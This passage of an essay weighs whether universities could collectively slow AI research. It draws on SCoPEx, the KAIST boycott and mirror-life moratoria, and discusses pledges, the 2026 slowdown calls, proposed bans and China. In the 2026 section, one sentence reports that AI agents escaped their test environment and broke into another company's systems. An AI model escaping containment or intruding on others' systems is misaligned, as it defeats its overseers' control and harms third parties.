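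In 2019 Harvard set up an outside committee to advise on the experiment. The researchers planned to test their balloon platform over Sweden in June 2021, but environmentalists and Indigenous groups objected. The committee recommended suspending any flights there until it had consulted the Swedish public, and the Keutsch Group agreed. The group never carried out any field tests, and Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes this to the opposition.

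According to *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's notice by Shaw and Stock, the team suspended work on the experiment in August 2023, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing it. People often say that Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, but the advisers could slow Keutsch down and he chose to stop, so no board had to overrule him. Harvard continued its other research on solar geoengineering.

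This experiment ended and doesn't seem to have moved elsewhere. The company Stardust is developing its own reflective particles, but the University of Chicago's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* dates its founding to 2023, before Keutsch gave up. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company told investors it had already tested particles outdoors, which the public hadn't known. Stardust later said it had been checking its measuring equipment with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. According to SRM360, the company has raised $75 million, more than any other recipient in the field.

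Stardust would probably exist whatever Harvard had done, but scientists who want to check its claims now have one fewer open experiment to compare them with. Keith told DW that competition between private investors works well for products that are easy to test, but that he is much more sceptical of it where "the whole issue is trust." His worry also applies to AI. If only the laboratories that publish their work and answer to outside advisers stop, the public will know less about what the others are doing.

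### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. It also reported that Hanwha's chief executive had spoken of combining AI with existing weapons systems.

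Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott of KAIST. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018), the signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control." They had already asked for this assurance and not received it.

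KAIST answered within hours of the letter's publication that it had no intention of developing such weapons, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. Within five days, all 56 signatories had called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

The boycott worked quickly because the signatories could withhold contact with leading researchers abroad, which KAIST wanted, and because its president could meet their demand with a single statement. KAIST could also agree without giving up the centre or Hanwha's money.

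The result was modest for the same reason. In 2020 Hanwha agreed to support research at KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). In July 2025 it signed an agreement with KAIST and other universities on AI for air defence, including software to help commanders choose weapons (Asia Economy, *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*). Hanwha has also helped set up a centre for AI in electronic warfare on KAIST's campus (Chen, *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*). None of this necessarily breaks KAIST's promise, since a person could still decide whether to fire. The signatories had not opposed all military AI either, and Walsh thought clearing a minefield was a perfect job for a robot. But the signatories had no way to inspect the centre,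 so they had to trust KAIST to keep its word.

A boycott over frontier AI would be harder to settle. A university can agree not to build weapons that choose their own targets and still keep most of its AI department, but a demand not to speed up AI could cover a large part of the department's work.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators rely partly on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread deadly infections among people, animals and plants.

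Some of the biologists who now warn about mirror bacteria once hoped to make them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many of the people involved in a 2019 National Science Foundation meeting had changed their minds by 2024. That December, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and others had already stopped their own research on mirror cells, ZME Science reported.

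Other institutions followed. UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, written for the United Nations, rates the risk from individual mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror organisms that can reproduce as extraordinarily high. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization published a similar explanation in February 2026 and that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. It also reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government rules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records further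 discussion at a workshop.

*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria. That is the best result of these four refusals, but nobody was able to make mirror bacteria in 2024, so the agreement has not yet really been tested.

The biologists had several advantages. Some of those who gave up the work might have been the first to do it, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. No company was selling mirror bacteria or had promised investors that it would. The biologists could also draw a fairly clear line at organisms that reproduce, which left chemists free to study mirror molecules as possible drugs.

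The line is less clear for the steps leading up to a mirror cell. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help manufacture drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to two articles published in *Nature* that September on how far to restrict such research, one of them by Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules. Nearly all AI work resembles the ribosome, because each stronger model has immediate uses and nobody knows which one will be as dangerous as a mirror bacterium.

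### How many groups should have to agree

The mirror-life agreement is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse because a single laboratory could undo it. In the earlier example, ten groups each had a 10 percent chance of error, so there was a 65 percent chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead. With fifty groups, that chance would be 99.5 percent. To bring the combined risk for ten groups down to 10 percent, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1 percent.

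Groups can also reduce the risk by agreeing that none will go ahead until a certain number of them have judged the project safe. But the rule could block good research. Suppose each of the ten groups decides independently, with a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe one.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project is blocked |
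|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost none |
| 2 | 26% | Almost none |
| 3 | 7% | Less than one in a million |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | Almost none | 65% |

Giving every group a veto makes dangerous research less likely to go ahead but safe research more likely to be blocked. Requiring three or five approvals instead removes most of the danger and blocks very little safe research. Laboratories that consult one another about a risky AI paper could agree on such a number in advance.

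The table assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten depend on grants from the same company, or have read the same misleading study, ten approvals may be worth little more than one. The rule also works only if every group follows it. The two students at Brown released their copy of GPT-2 even though they knew that others were holding back.

### Conditional pledges

Many universities might be willing to stop some research if others did, but not to go first and lose staff and grants for nothing. A conditional pledge removes that risk because it binds nobody until enough others have signed. Suppose 20 universities would each give up research on making AI training cheaper if at least 14 others did the same. If each waits for the others, none will stop. If the pledge takes effect at 15 signatures, all 20 can sign it and then stop together.

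*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge for employees of AI companies, inspired by the mirror-life researchers. Each employee would promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months once enough people at every frontier lab had signed. A website would confirm where signatories worked, keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish a running total for each company without naming the company. Once the pledge took effect, signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

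The proposal has practical problems, most of which it acknowledges. Nobody has a risk-free way to check where signatories work without alerting their employers. Signatories on American work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing a job. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless staff at those labs joined in.

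Tenured professors would risk much less by refusing than company staff would, since they can change their research topic without losing their jobs. Their doctoral students might have as much to lose as anyone. Since universities can't easily promise restraint for their researchers, laboratory heads could sign a pledge for their own groups, as the protein designers did.

If all academics supply about 4 percent of progress, as estimated earlier, a pledge covering half of that contribution would delay AI by only about two weeks over two years. An academic pledge might do more good by making it easier for company researchers to sign one of their own.

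### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

By July 2026 many people in AI companies were asking governments to help them slow down together. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes a statement that more than 1,100 of them had signed by the end of that month. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of pacing AI that does AI research. They wanted to be able to "buy time" if AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

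Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. The signed statement is close to a conditional pledge, but signers did not have to say what they would stop doing or how many others would have to stop first, and such a pledge needs those details to work. John Schulman, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the means without waiting for the government.

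In September Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei proposed putting independent safety reviewers inside companies, then setting common standards among democracies, and eventually reaching global agreements. Companies can do some of this without a treaty, and OpenAI had already paused part of its frontier development that summer after its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. But the New York legislator Alex Bores told people to watch what companies pay their lobbyists to do, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported.

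According to Homeland Security Newswire, scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, as they did at Asilomar, but commercial rivals rarely do. If so, universities could probably agree to restrain themselves more easily than Anthropic and OpenAI could, though universities have far less to hold back.

### What a ban would mean for universities

A law would bind even laboratories that refused to sign any agreement. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a person who broke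 the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and an entity would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company.

The ban would apply to any "person or entity", which should include professors and universities, but Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention universities or research papers. Their broad definition of superintelligence would cover any system that matched people across a wide range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. No university model is close to that, but an academic who improved one of the best open-weight models might have more reason to worry. The permanent ban probably wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a paper on a faster training method, because a paper is not an AI system.

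The temporary pause could affect universities more, depending on what "advanced AI development" means. Few academics would be affected if it means only training very large models. But if it also includes inventing ways to train them, a doctoral student working on cheaper training would have to wait for the new agency's rules.

A related House bill by George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would have a federal standards institute monitor how companies use AI to do AI research (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*). The monitoring would not restrict anyone's work.

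The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers would go much further. Its ban on research towards superintelligence would apply even if nobody trained a large model, and would extend to research that makes the treaty harder to verify. A department with four chips would be too small to be monitored, but its student still could not keep looking for a cheaper way to train frontier models, or publish one. The treaty might also ban work on spreading a training run across many small clusters, because inspectors would find small clusters harder to spot than a large one.

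The treaty fits the way universities contribute to AI better than the bill does, since most of the academic methods on Barnett's list needed very little computing power. It would also restrict academic freedom far more than MIT did. MIT only barred its staff from doing certain work at MIT, so they continued it nearby, but the treaty would leave researchers nowhere to do it.

The Kalven committee thought a university had a duty to oppose threats to free inquiry, so a president who followed its report might feel obliged to fight the treaty. Supporters of the treaty could answer that human extinction would also end free inquiry, and that governments already ban publishing nuclear weapon designs. I think that answer succeeds if the danger is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, but only for a narrow ban, because AI research that adds to the danger can be harder to recognise than a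 bomb design. FlashAttention, for example, looked like a paper about moving numbers around a chip.

### Competition with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown in September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, for the same reason.

This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but most of the proposals are for something else. The draft treaty depends on the United States and China both joining and checking up on each other. Sanders and Casar would pause American development first, but also make international agreements the aim of US policy. Amodei's plan ends in a global agreement too, though it includes strict limits on chip exports, which might make China less willing to sign.

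Another reply, from people who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, is that winning the race would be worth nothing. Gao called it a "deadly race" for this reason. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks engineers will solve the control problem in time, and the people making it also have to persuade the government in Beijing.

The objection is even weaker for academic papers. A method that Stanford publishes reaches Alibaba as soon as it reaches OpenAI. If Stanford keeps the method to itself, neither company gets it, and the one with more chips probably loses more. Bessent's argument is more relevant to partnerships, which help only the American company involved, and to training researchers who then work for American firms. Chinese universities could also continue after American ones stopped. Tsinghua alone contributed to four of the notable models of 2025.

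Chinese academics have joined international refusals before. A professor at Nanjing University signed the KAIST letter, and scientists from Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped write the warning about mirror bacteria. The biologists suggested guidelines named after Tianjin as a model for their own, according to ZME Science. But many of the Chinese government's plans depend on AI, while none depended on mirror bacteria or on a research centre in South Korea.
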